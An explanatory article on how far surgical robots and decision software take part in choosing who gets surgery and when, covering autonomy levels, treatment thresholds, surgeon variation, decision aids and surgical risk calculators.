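# Can a Machine Decide Who Needs Surgery and When? Surgical Robots, the Decision to Operate and Automated Triage

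## What surgical robots do, and which decisions come before them

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds or moves instruments during an operation. The US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cleared the first one in 1993, an arm called AESOP that held the surgeon's camera. The best known today is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, looks at a three-dimensional picture of the inside of the patient and moves two hand controls. The robot's arms reproduce those movements on a smaller scale. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, report a worldwide total of almost 7,000 da Vinci units and more than 10 million procedures. Other robots mill bone for an artificial knee, cut away prostate tissue with a jet of water, or harvest hair follicles for transplant.

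With every surgical robot in the reviews and experiments discussed below, people decide which patient should have which operation, and when, before the robot starts work. Some software influences those decisions by using records, scans and test results to produce a score or a recommendation. A hospital could use this software even if its surgeons did every operation by hand.

### From arrival to incision

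Three judgements come before an operation. Indication is the judgement that a particular patient should have a particular operation. Timing is the judgement of when to operate: now, within hours or days, later, or only if something changes. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, or deciding who goes first when care is scarce.

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman walks into an emergency department at nine in the evening with pain under her right ribs. In triage, a nurse measures her pulse, temperature and blood pressure and gives her an urgency rating, which determines whether she waits ten minutes or three hours. An emergency doctor then examines her and orders blood tests and an ultrasound scan, which shows gallstones and a thickened gallbladder wall. The doctor diagnoses an inflamed gallbladder, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

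The surgeon on call considers that question. The woman has a weak heart, so an anaesthetist gives an opinion on whether she would tolerate a general anaesthetic. The surgeon explains what removal would involve and what might happen without it, and she agrees to have the gallbladder out. This decision to operate is called the indication, and she and the surgeon make it together. A different surgeon might have advised antibiotics alone. They then discuss whether to operate during this hospital stay or let the inflammation settle and bring her back some weeks later. They choose surgery within the next two days.

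There is one emergency operating theatre, and a man with a perforated bowel also needs it. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the theatre coordinator decide to treat him first. This is also triage, here in the sense of deciding who goes first. The following afternoon, the surgeon chooses a keyhole approach for the waiting patient and makes the incision. If the hospital has a robot and the surgeon wants it for this case, the surgeon starts using it at this stage.

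In practice, these decisions don't always follow in order, because staff revisit them as results come in. If her temperature had climbed overnight, the surgeon would have changed "within two days" to "now", and she would have moved up the queue. If a second scan had shown a different cause for the pain, she would no longer have had an indication for the operation. Software could take part in any one of these decisions without being involved in the others.

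### The levels of autonomy

Engineers and surgeons usually rate a surgical robot's level of autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person controlling it, on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the version that most later writers have built on, which has six levels, from 0 to 5. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a closely related scale to the machines on the US market. They screened 37,981 records in the FDA's databases, going back to 2015, and found 49 distinct surgical robots. The table shows the 2017 definitions beside the 2024 count.

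| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared in the US, to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the user's commands, as a tele-operated arm does | No separate count |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or steadies an instrument while a person keeps continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task that a person starts, such as a row of stitches | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies for a task; a person selects or approves one | 3 |
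| 4, high autonomy | "Can make medical decisions" under a qualified doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | 0 |

The medical decisions that Yang and colleagues have in mind at Level 4 fall within an operation that someone has already ordered, although the level's wording seems to contradict the claim that robots do not decide who needs surgery. Their example is a "robotic resident", which performs the surgery while a senior surgeon supervises, as a trainee would. They add that at Levels 1 to 4 the treating physician remains largely in control and the devices essentially carry out the physician's commands, with varying amounts of detail left to the machine. Even Level 5, which they considered science fiction, is defined as a robot that can perform every procedure a general surgeon performs. The definition omits advising people against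 operations, which also takes up much of a general surgeon's time.

They also expected that, as robots took over more of the manual work, most of the specialist's role would shift towards diagnosis and decision-making, and surgeons' dexterity might decline. On that view, humans would still decide whether to operate even as the robots improved.

None of the 49 robots counted by Lee and colleagues is above Level 3. The three at Level 3 mill bone for knee and hip replacements, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles. In each case the software draws up a plan for the patient, and the surgeon reviews it and decides what the robot will carry out. Only 19 of the 49 robots came with data from clinical testing: all three at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The FDA seldom requires such data under the route by which it clears most of these devices. One researcher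 did the screening by hand, so a few robots may be missing or misclassified, though hardly enough to change the overall pattern.

The count stops in December 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated it. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) still relied on it. More recent surveys give no totals but also report little autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, puts most commercial systems at Level 0. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (May 2026) describes surgical robots as "fundamentally human-in-the-loop", with decisions still resting on direct control by clinicians.

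Experts grade the same machine differently, so the exact levels are only a rough guide. Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam, the water-jet robot for the prostate, at Level 2. Khanna and colleagues, using the same scale, put it at Level 3 because it follows a patient-specific plan without direct, real-time control by the surgeon. Bone milling is at Level 3 in the American count, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put it at Level 4 in *Surgery 4.0*.

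The same article also puts laser eye surgery at Level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, which means fixing it in position against the laser. The lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence, under real-time supervision. Gumbs and colleagues assign this level because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, alters the tissue. That is a reasonable criterion, but it does not measure medical decision-making. The sequence begins only after someone has judged that this eye should have the operation and has chosen the settings, so a machine can reach Level 4 without any part in deciding whether or when to operate.

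### An autonomous robot and eight gallbladders

The experiment closest to the popular idea of a robot surgeon dates from July 2025. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *SRT-H* that their system completed one stage of gallbladder removal without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders they tried. The organs were outside the body, and none had been used to train the system.

This stage is short but leaves little room for error. Two tubes connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, a duct that carries bile and an artery that supplies blood, and the surgeon has to close each with metal clips and cut it. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which published the training data, divides this stage into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, returning to a home position after each clip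 and after the cut, and does the same on the right tube.

DeepLearning.AI's summary of the full article, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, describes how two learned models control the robot. Every three seconds, a high-level model processes the five latest camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. It also flags whether something needs correcting and, if so, produces a small corrective instruction. A low-level model turns the instruction into roughly the next two seconds of movement. Both models learned by imitating recordings of people operating the robot. The team deliberately started some recordings from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, so that the models would also learn how to recover.

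The recovery training seems to have mattered. The high-level model picked the right next step 97% of the time, but it picked the right correction, from 18 possible kinds, only 70% of the time. A poor correction doesn't necessarily ruin a step, because the model processes new images three seconds later and can issue another. A video on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier closing in on both tubes at once before a correction steers it to a single tube. According to the page, long procedures are hard because every task has to succeed, so small failure rates compound. For example, a hypothetical robot that got each of 17 tasks right 99% of the time and could not recover from errors would finish the whole sequence only about 84% of the time.

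Eight successes out of eight is a good result, but the sample is small. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in every ten would still succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time. The system was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved its instruments less and did so more smoothly. It also paused for people to load clips and change tools. The test used organs on a bench, which do not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

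People also selected the tissues used for training. Before recording, staff dissected each organ until both tubes were clearly visible, and Hansen and colleagues report that they excluded about 10% of the tissues because the anatomy was abnormal, for instance because an artery branched or crossed the duct. This is sensible when building a dataset. But a surgeon who finds such an artery in a living patient has to decide whether to carry on, change the plan or stop, and the models had no recordings of that decision to learn from.

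Robots have performed narrower tasks in living animals. An earlier robot, STAR, stitched bowel together in live pigs, with results that Khanna and colleagues call comparable to manual keyhole surgery. *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), a December announcement from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a robot trained in simulation that held tissue aside and picked up gauze in live animals with no further training in the physical world. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) describes work at the University of California San Diego in which humanoid robots removed whole gallbladders from live pigs, but surgeons steered them from a distance, which is Level 0 on the 2017 scale. None of these reports describes an autonomous robot removing a gallbladder from a living person.

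### Four functions and four degrees of delegation

A single grade from 0 to 5 doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, is more specific. Nagy and Haidegger explain that it rates a medical system on four functions: generating an option, selecting an option, executing it and monitoring it. The 0-to-5 levels simplify this scheme.

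With the Level 3 bone-milling robot, planning software generates a plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the cutting. In the gallbladder experiment, the machine performed all four functions, but it could choose only from 17 tasks and 18 kinds of correction, and none of the tasks was to stop and leave the gallbladder in place.

The four functions also apply to the decisions made before surgery. For the woman in the emergency department, the options were to operate that night, within two days or some weeks later, or to give antibiotics alone. Software could generate that list, select from it, or execute the choice by booking the theatre. It could also monitor her temperature and blood results overnight and reopen the decision if they worsened. The levels do not apply to these tasks, because they grade robots and none of the tasks involves a surgical instrument.

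What matters for such software is how much of the decision it holds. There are four degrees of delegation:

1. The software informs. It shows the surgeon an estimate of her risk of a serious complication, and people do everything else.
2. The software recommends. It names one option, surgery within two days, and nothing happens until somebody accepts it.
3. The software acts unless overruled. It books her into the theatre for the next afternoon, and the booking stands unless the surgeon cancels it.
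4. The software acts alone within stated limits. It moves her up the queue whenever her results cross values that the hospital fixed in advance, and nobody reviews the individual case.

The step from the second degree to the third is larger than it looks. If the surgeon is busy and does nothing, the woman gets no place on the list under the second degree, where the machine only makes a recommendation, but she goes to the operating theatre under the third.

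Many heart patients already live with a device that operates at the fourth degree. An implanted defibrillator senses the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous one, with no clinician involved at that moment. Gumbs and colleagues call such devices "level 5 in all but name". The label fits only the shock, whose timing the device controls entirely, because a cardiologist and the patient had to agree beforehand to implant the defibrillator.

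## How the decision to operate weighs benefit, harm and the patient's wishes

Surgeons often have to recommend for or against an operation before the diagnosis is certain. Operating usually helps if the patient has the suspected disease, but otherwise it puts them through pain and risk for no benefit. In the 1970s two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how probable a disease has to be for treatment to be the better choice. This probability, called the treatment threshold, depends on how much good the treatment would do, how much harm it would do, and how much each matters to the patient.

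### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient has pain in the lower right belly that may be from appendicitis. The patient either has appendicitis or doesn't, and the surgeon either operates or doesn't, so there are four possible results. The table gives each an illustrative score, where 100 is the best.

| | Surgeon operates | Surgeon does not operate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has appendicitis | 95 | 85 |
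| Patient does not have appendicitis | 98 | 100 |

For a patient with appendicitis, operating is better by 10 points. This is the net benefit, B. For a patient without it, operating is worse by 2 points, which is the net harm, H. Let p be the probability of appendicitis. Operating gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so the two choices are equally good when

p × B = (1 − p) × H

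Solving for p gives the threshold:

p = H / (H + B)

With B = 10 and H = 2, the threshold is 2/12, or about 17%. It is low because missing a case is five times as bad as operating unnecessarily. If the probability of appendicitis is 20%, the surgeon should operate, even though four out of five such patients would have a healthy appendix. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm.

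A second patient fears the harm three times as much, perhaps because she cares for a disabled husband and can't spend a week in bed. Her H is 6, so her threshold is 6/16, or 37.5%. If a scan puts the probability of appendicitis at 25% for both patients, only the first should have the operation.

The figure of 37.5% assumes that she minds the harm more only if the operation proves unnecessary. She might mind it just as much if she did have appendicitis, since her husband would still be alone for a week. The operation's benefit to her would then fall from 10 points to 6, and her threshold would rise to 6/12, or 50%. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a version of the formula that works this way, with a separate weight for how much the patient minds the harm of treatment. Software that asks patients about their fears would have to distinguish between these two cases, because their thresholds differ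 by 12.5 percentage points.

Surgeons can also order another test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two further thresholds for that choice. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Between the two, a test is worth its risks because its result could change the decision. MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a clinical reference, still describes the thresholds in much the same terms.

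Sometimes the diagnosis is already clear. The woman with the inflamed gallbladder has had her scan, and the surgeon now needs to judge how likely she is to have more trouble if the gallbladder stays in. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using the original formula here, because it would count a further attack twice, once as the disease and once as the harm of not treating it. They set the probability of disease to 1 and instead calculate a threshold for the risk of the bad outcome, which equals the harm of treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. For example, if surgery prevents 90% of further attacks and its harm is as bad as a 9% chance of an attack, the operation is worthwhile when her risk without it is above 10%. If she minds the harm of surgery three times as much, the threshold rises to 30%.

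Few clinicians do these calculations. Djulbegovic and colleagues say the main reason is that the calculated thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use. They suggest that some of the gap comes from applying the wrong formula and leaving out what patients value. They add that nobody can know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm a particular patient, so the numbers have to come from groups of similar patients.

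### Facts, values and missing context

The probability of appendicitis and the rate of wound infection after surgery are matters of fact, even when nobody knows them exactly. How bad an infection or a month off work would be for a particular patient is a matter of value. B and H each combine fact and value, because they depend on how often something happens and how much the patient would mind it.

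Software can estimate the factual part of the decision (the next section examines how accurately), but the tools in common use cover only some of it. Ho, Towe and colleagues (2024), in *Mortality burden from variation in provision of surgical care*, note that the risk calculator American surgeons use most gives the chance of death and complications after an operation, but not the chance without one. A surgeon who wants to compare the two has to estimate the second from experience.

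The decision to operate also depends on facts about the patient's circumstances and the hospital that the medical record often lacks. A patient who lives alone on the third floor will find recovery harder than one with a partner at home. The surgeon on call may have done the operation five hundred times or only five, and intensive care may have no free bed. A surgeon can ask about these things, but a program that reads only the record can't take the missing facts into account.

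Missing context can also make software look better than it is. *Intelligent, Autonomous Machines in Surgery* (Loftus, Filiberto and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that recommended drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When clinicians happened to give the recommended doses, just under 20% of patients died. The further clinicians departed from the recommendations, the more patients died, up to 60%. Loftus and colleagues point out that clinicians may have departed from the recommendations because of symptoms or examination findings that the program did not have, and that these findings may also have meant the patient was more likely to die. The death rates therefore do not show that the clinicians should have followed the program.

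### How much surgeons disagree

Rachael Acker and colleagues measured how often surgeons operate in *Quick Cuts*, a study published in November 2025, which they summarised for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. They examined every patient who entered hospital with an emergency general surgery condition in three US states from 2016 to 2020. These are urgent conditions, such as an inflamed gallbladder or colon, that doctors can treat with or without an operation. The average surgeon operated on 55% of their patients with these conditions, and individual surgeons' rates ranged from 1% to 93%.

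Emergency patients usually get whichever surgeon is on call, so surgeons in the same hospital should see broadly similar patients. Differences between patients are therefore unlikely to explain the whole range of operation rates. The extremes probably overstate the disagreement, though, because the rate depends heavily on the disease. Among the 365,514 older Americans Ho and colleagues studied, surgeons operated on 81% of those with appendicitis, 59% with an inflamed gallbladder and only 5% with diverticulitis, an inflammation of the colon. A surgeon who saw mostly diverticulitis would have a very low rate without being unusual. Acker and colleagues also found that most surgeons had a different rate for each condition.

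Even a much narrower range would mean that two identical patients could get different treatment because they arrived on different nights. This is a reason to want software that applies the same reasoning to everyone, but also a reason not to train that software to imitate past decisions. A program trained on the records of a surgeon who operates on nearly everybody will recommend surgery for nearly everybody, and it will score well when its developers test it against that surgeon's decisions.

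Hospitals also differ in how readily they operate. *Local Instrumental Variable Methods to Address Confounding and Heterogeneity* uses English hospital data from 2009 to 2019 to show that a hospital's past tendency to operate strongly predicts whether its next patient has emergency surgery, even after adjustment for differences between patients. This held for appendicitis, diverticular disease and abdominal wall hernias.

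The patient's wishes may have had little influence on the recorded choice. In *A National survey of surgeons' perspectives on the treatment of adults*, which concerned acute appendicitis, most surgeons said that they rarely or never discussed antibiotics-only treatment with eligible patients. They had reason to be reluctant, since in one trial with long follow-up, appendicitis came back within a year in 27.3% of the patients who had only antibiotics, and within five years in 39.1%. But about six in ten had no recurrence in those five years, and some patients would gladly accept that risk to avoid an operation. If nobody told them about the option, the record of their surgery doesn't show that they preferred it.

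Past decisions still contain some information. Ho and colleagues built a model that estimated how likely each patient was to have an operation, based on diagnosis, age, frailty and other recorded data. They treated its output as the average decision and looked at the 14.5% of patients whose treatment differed from what it predicted. Of these, 7.9% died in hospital, compared with 3.3% of the others, and the difference persisted after adjustment for diagnosis, frailty and shock. They conclude that more standard treatment could save lives. That may be right, but the analysis has the same problem as the sepsis program, because some surgeons may have departed from the average when they could see that their patient was sicker than the database codes implied. A sensible use for such a model would be to prompt a second look at unusual decisions, without assuming that they are wrong.

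### What surgeons earn by operating

Money is one possible reason for the variation. Acker and colleagues note that American insurers pay more for operations than for treatment without surgery, and that many surgeons' contracts include targets for the number of procedures. *Policy-Oriented Research on Improved Physician Incentives for Higher Value Health Care* points out that paying per procedure matters most when the person who earns the fee also influences whether the procedure takes place. This is usually the case in elective surgery.

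The US military's health system allows a fairly direct comparison, because some of its patients see salaried surgeons in military hospitals and others see private surgeons who earn a fee for each operation. Schoenfeld, Holly and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems*, examined 304,908 operations on the shoulder, knee, wrist and ankle. They classed an operation as low-value if trials and earlier studies gave little reason to expect a benefit, for example trimming torn knee cartilage, with no other procedure, in someone over 40. In military hospitals 20% of the operations were low-value, compared with 35% in the private sector. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of an operation being low-value were 41% higher in the private sector.

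The pattern did not hold for every operation. When Schoenfeld and colleagues excluded active-duty soldiers, low-value knee cartilage and ankle operations were more common in the military hospitals. Paying surgeons a salary therefore doesn't prevent unnecessary surgery. But Dutch data in *The effect of physician remuneration on regional variation in hospital treatments* suggest that fees still matter. Where patients made 1% more of their visits to doctors who earned fees rather than salaries, the number of cataract treatments rose by about 0.27%.

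Software earns nothing from an operation, but it can learn from past decisions in its training records that these incentives influenced. The incentives can also influence the values chosen for B and H. If a hospital that profits from knee surgery set a low value for H, the software would recommend surgery more often, and no single recommendation would look wrong.

### Asking patients what they want

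A decision aid is a booklet, video or program that explains the options to a patient and helps them work out which one they prefer. Researchers usually judge these aids by decision quality. *An individualized patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) based patient decision aid*, the protocol for a trial in knee surgery, defines a good decision in a standard way, as one in which the patient understands the options and gets the treatment that fits their values. A good decision in this sense can still lead to a bad result.

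Software can measure a patient's preferences in several ways. One of the oldest methods, the standard gamble, produces a number that could be used directly in the threshold formula. The patient imagines choosing between living with a bad knee for good and having a treatment that either cures it or kills them. The program raises or lowers the risk of death until the patient can't choose. If that happens at a 5% risk, for example, the answer implies that the bad knee takes away 5% of the value of full health. Many people find the question strange, and their answers can change with the wording.

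Joint Insights, a commercial decision aid for people with knee arthritis, uses simpler questions. Patients rate how much lasting pain relief they want, how ready they are to take time off to recover and how much surgical risk they would accept, each on a scale from "non-surgical management" to "surgical management". A machine-learning model trained on more than 700,000 people who had a knee replacement then estimates the patient's chances of improvement and of complications. The patient and surgeon receive the ratings and estimates in one report and discuss them. The software does not combine the two to recommend a treatment, so it stays at the first degree of delegation, in which it only informs the people weighing the decision.

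Two randomized trials at the same university clinic in Texas have compared the decision aid with education about arthritis that did not include the ratings or predictions. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, analysed 129 patients. Those with the full aid gave the decision process an average score of 68.9 out of 100, against 48.8 for the others. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, repeated the comparison with 201 patients, and the scores were 84.4 with the full aid and 71.4 without it. Patients with the full aid also reported less regret six to nine months later, and 91% of them got the treatment they preferred, against 76% of the others.

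The process score comes from patients' own accounts of the consultation, such as how fully they discussed the reasons for and against surgery. Patients and surgeons knew who had the full aid, and one of the two surgeons who saw the patients had helped to develop it. Every patient in the intervention group had both the preference questions and the machine-learning predictions, so the trials can't separate their effects. In the 2025 trial, the full-aid group scored 22 points higher for knee function, on a scale of 100, after six to nine months, compared with a difference of about 5 points in the first trial. It is hard to believe that a report read before a single appointment had so large an effect. Most patients in both groups of the later trial had no operation, so better selection for surgery can't explain much of the difference.

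In both trials, patients given the full aid were more likely to have a knee replacement, 23% against 12% in the first and 25% against 15% in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself. In the two trials combined, 41 of 170 patients had the operation with the full aid against 22 of 160 without it, and by a rough calculation chance would produce a gap that large only about two times in a hundred. The aid may make surgery more attractive because it gives personal predictions for knee replacement but none for exercise or weight loss.

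A Danish trial of a paper booklet, with no AI, suggests the opposite. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, randomly assigned 20 surgeons seeing patients with severe hip or knee arthritis either to go through the booklet with them during the consultation or to carry on as usual. Decision quality was nearly the same in both groups among the 581 patients analysed: 43% with the booklet and 44% without it were well informed and got the treatment they preferred. But surgeons scheduled 65% of the booklet group for surgery, compared with 87% of the others. By six months the gap had narrowed to 79% against 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups may also have differed from the start, since knee patients in the booklet group rated their own health higher.

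### Whether anyone can delegate a value judgement

According to Loftus and colleagues, the ethical problems that autonomous machines would bring to surgery include liability for errors, the loss of jobs and the difficulty of matching decisions to patients' values. One could go further and argue that nobody should delegate a value-laden judgement to a machine. Records can show how often infections follow an operation, but not how much a particular patient would mind one. Any weight that software gives to that harm would reflect what its developers, the hospital or earlier patients cared about, and acting on it would impose their values on the person who has to live with the result.

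One reply is that a program needs no values of its own, because the patient can supply the weights. When the second patient with suspected appendicitis says that she fears the harm three times as much, the program can calculate her threshold as 37.5%. She still controls the part of the decision that depends on her values. Surgeons, by contrast, often apply their own weights without saying so. A surgeon who never mentions antibiotics, for example, has already decided how much the patient would dislike a recurrence.

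This reply works only if patients already know how much weight they give each outcome, and many don't until they have talked the decision over. Suppose a program asks the woman with gallstones, at nine in the evening and in pain, how much surgical risk she would accept, and she chooses a number. Then the anaesthetist explains what a general anaesthetic might do to her weak heart, and the surgeon asks what she has planned for the next few weeks. She mentions her daughter's wedding, and realises that she would rather take a larger risk now than be ill on the day. Her answer changes because she had never had a reason to think about the question before, not because her first number was a mistake.

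The Danish trial offers some support for this. A week after the consultation, 58% of patients in each group were well informed. But 65% of those who had gone through the booklet with their surgeon wanted a joint replacement, compared with 76% of the others. If the groups were alike at the start, which is uncertain, the conversation changed what patients wanted without changing how much they knew. In both groups, more than one in eight patients were still unsure.

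A program can do the calculation, but a weight that the patient enters beforehand should be treated as provisional. The patient needs a chance to revise it after talking to someone, and the program can then recalculate. Software could take part in that conversation, but it would then influence the preferences it was supposed to record. The knee trials suggest that this could happen, since the choice of which predictions to display may have moved patients towards surgery. Surgeons influence patients too, but a patient can at least ask a surgeon why they favour an operation, or see another surgeon.

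The patient's weights matter more in some cases than in others, and software could help by calculating how high the harm rating would have to be to change the decision. With a 25% probability of appendicitis and a benefit of 10 points, operating is the better choice as long as the patient rates the harm below about 3.3 points. Many patients would rate it higher and many lower, so the ratings are worth discussing at length. If the probability were 95%, the harm would have to exceed 190 points to change the decision, so almost any patient's weights would lead to surgery.

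Other emergencies are less clear. *Under Pressure* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2018) describes interviews with 20 hospital surgeons, most of whom reported feeling pressure to operate in severe emergencies even when they believed the patient would not benefit. For a frail patient who will probably die soon with or without surgery, the diagnosis may be certain and B still close to zero. B depends on whether a few more weeks, perhaps in intensive care, are worth having. A patient too ill to speak can't say how much weight to give those weeks, so the surgeon has to ask someone who knows them.

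## Predicting risk and estimating whether surgery helps

To apply a treatment threshold, a surgeon has to know how likely a bad outcome is and how much an operation would change that likelihood. Risk calculators estimate the likelihood, and the better ones are about as accurate as surgeons. The effect of surgery is much harder to estimate, because no patient can both have an operation and go without it.

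### What a risk calculator does

A risk calculator uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an event, usually death or a complication in the weeks after an operation. Developers build one by fitting a statistical model to the records of thousands of past patients.

POTTER, short for Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk, is a phone app for emergency operations. *Artificial intelligence in emergency surgery* (De Simone et al., 2026) reports that its developers trained it on more than 380,000 cases from an American surgical database. The model is a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question (*Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections*). A hypothetical 80-year-old might be asked for a kidney test result next, while a 30-year-old might be asked about breathing. A fact can therefore weigh heavily for one patient and never come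 up for another, which isn't possible with a score that adds up the same points for everybody.

MySurgeryRisk, from the University of Florida, reads the electronic record directly, so nobody has to type in the data. The original version used 285 variables from 51,457 patients, according to *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications*. Some clinicians were reluctant to trust it because those patients all came from one institution. In *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuilt it with data from 508,097 hospital stays for major surgery at 14 institutions. The new version uses 99 inputs, including age, other illnesses, laboratory results and the type of operation. It estimates the probabilities of intensive care, mechanical ventilation, acute kidney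 injury and death before leaving hospital.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Discrimination is how well a calculator ranks patients by risk. The area under the curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic, measures this as the probability that the calculator gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Tossing a coin would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

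Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in every 100 should have the event. A calculator can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If a programming error halved every prediction, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a surgeon using a threshold of 10% would make the wrong choice for everyone whose true risk lay between 10% and 20%.

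*Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery* compared a prediction model with three surgeons in estimating the risk of complications after removal of part of the gullet. Their AUCs barely differed, but the model predicted too many complications, with only 69 occurring for every 100 predicted, while all three surgeons predicted too few.

The new MySurgeryRisk does well on both measures. Ren and colleagues tested it on the most recent 97,532 operations, which they had kept out of the training data. The AUC ranged from 0.92 for kidney injury to 0.95 for death. Predicted and actual rates agreed closely up to about 40%, but above 50% the models overestimated the risks of death and ventilation.

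Most patients whom the model flags as likely to die will survive, despite its AUC of 0.95, because deaths are rare. Only 797 of the test operations, or 0.8%, ended in death in hospital. At the cut-off that Ren and colleagues chose, the model flagged 91% of the patients who died and 16% of those who lived. By a rough calculation, about 725 of some 16,000 flagged patients died, or between 4% and 5%. A flag could reasonably prompt an extra visit from the anaesthetist, but it is a poor reason to cancel an operation.

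The model was also less reliable for patients transferred from other hospitals, perhaps because details went missing, and for those whose body chemistry was already badly disturbed. Many surgical emergencies involve patients of both kinds. Ren and colleagues had not tested the models outside the 14 institutions.

POTTER has had more testing, although much of it used the same American database that supplied the training cases. De Simone and colleagues report that its AUCs in the original study were 0.92 for death and 0.84 for complications. In a later test on 59,955 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery, its AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 for septic shock, respiratory failure and kidney failure. *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator* describes the first test outside the United States, in which it also performed well, though on only 194 patients at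 one Brazilian hospital. POTTER's accuracy falls with age, from an AUC of 0.84 in patients aged 65 to 74 to 0.71 in those aged 85 and over, although the oldest patients are often the ones for whom a surgeon most wants help.

### Calculators compared with surgeons

Calculators often predict outcomes a little better than surgeons do and sometimes worse, depending on the complication. ACS Brief's *Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (2025), a notice from the American College of Surgeons, goes further than the evidence supports when it describes POTTER as having predicted outcomes better than surgeons.

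El Moheb and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery*, wrote up 150 real emergency cases as they had first presented. Fifteen surgeons predicted outcomes within 30 days of the operation. The AI tool POTTER had a higher AUC than the surgeons for death (0.88 against 0.84), ventilator dependence (0.93 against 0.83), bleeding and pneumonia. For septic shock, both scored 0.82. Another 15 surgeons, who saw POTTER's predictions first, were better than the unaided group at predicting death but worse at predicting septic shock. The surgeons worked from written cases, so they couldn't look at the patients, which is how they normally pick up much of what a form leaves out.

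*Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators* reports a different result in a different set of 150 emergency patients. The AUCs for death were 0.843 for surgeons and 0.848 for POTTER, a negligible difference with only 23 deaths. Surgeons predicted prolonged ventilation better, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.72 for POTTER.

The largest collection of such comparisons is *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a systematic review covering 34 studies and 33,657 patients. "Gestalt" means the surgeon's overall impression. Surgeons ranked patients well by their risk of death but consistently overestimated that risk. One possible reason is that they were thinking beyond the 30 days the researchers had in mind, since in three studies their predictions fitted later deaths better. Another is that they remember patients who died more vividly than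 those who survived.

Surgeons' accuracy varies widely by complication. In a 2022 study of the earlier MySurgeryRisk, *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, surgeons' first estimates had an AUC of 0.92 for wound complications but only 0.60 for blood clots in the veins, where the algorithm was clearly better. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, a 2019 pilot study by Brennan and colleagues found that surgeons' estimates of kidney injury and intensive care admission improved after they saw the algorithm's. It therefore makes sense to use a calculator for the complications that surgeons predict poorly.

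*Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, a survey conducted in one American health system in 2019 and 2020, found that only 20.8% of surgeons used risk calculators most or all of the time. De Simone and colleagues found no prospective study of whether the POTTER calculator changes how quickly surgeons decide or what happens to patients.

### Why a high risk does not settle the question

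Suppose a calculator gives the man with the perforated bowel a 30% chance of dying after surgery. That is alarming, and a program that advised against all operations with a risk above 20% would turn him down. But if his chance of dying without surgery is 90%, the operation is plainly worth having. A second patient has a 1% risk of dying from the repair of a small hernia that gives him no trouble, and a 0.1% risk if he leaves it alone. The calculator would rate his operation as far safer, although on these figures it can only shorten his life. (All the percentages in this paragraph are illustrative.)

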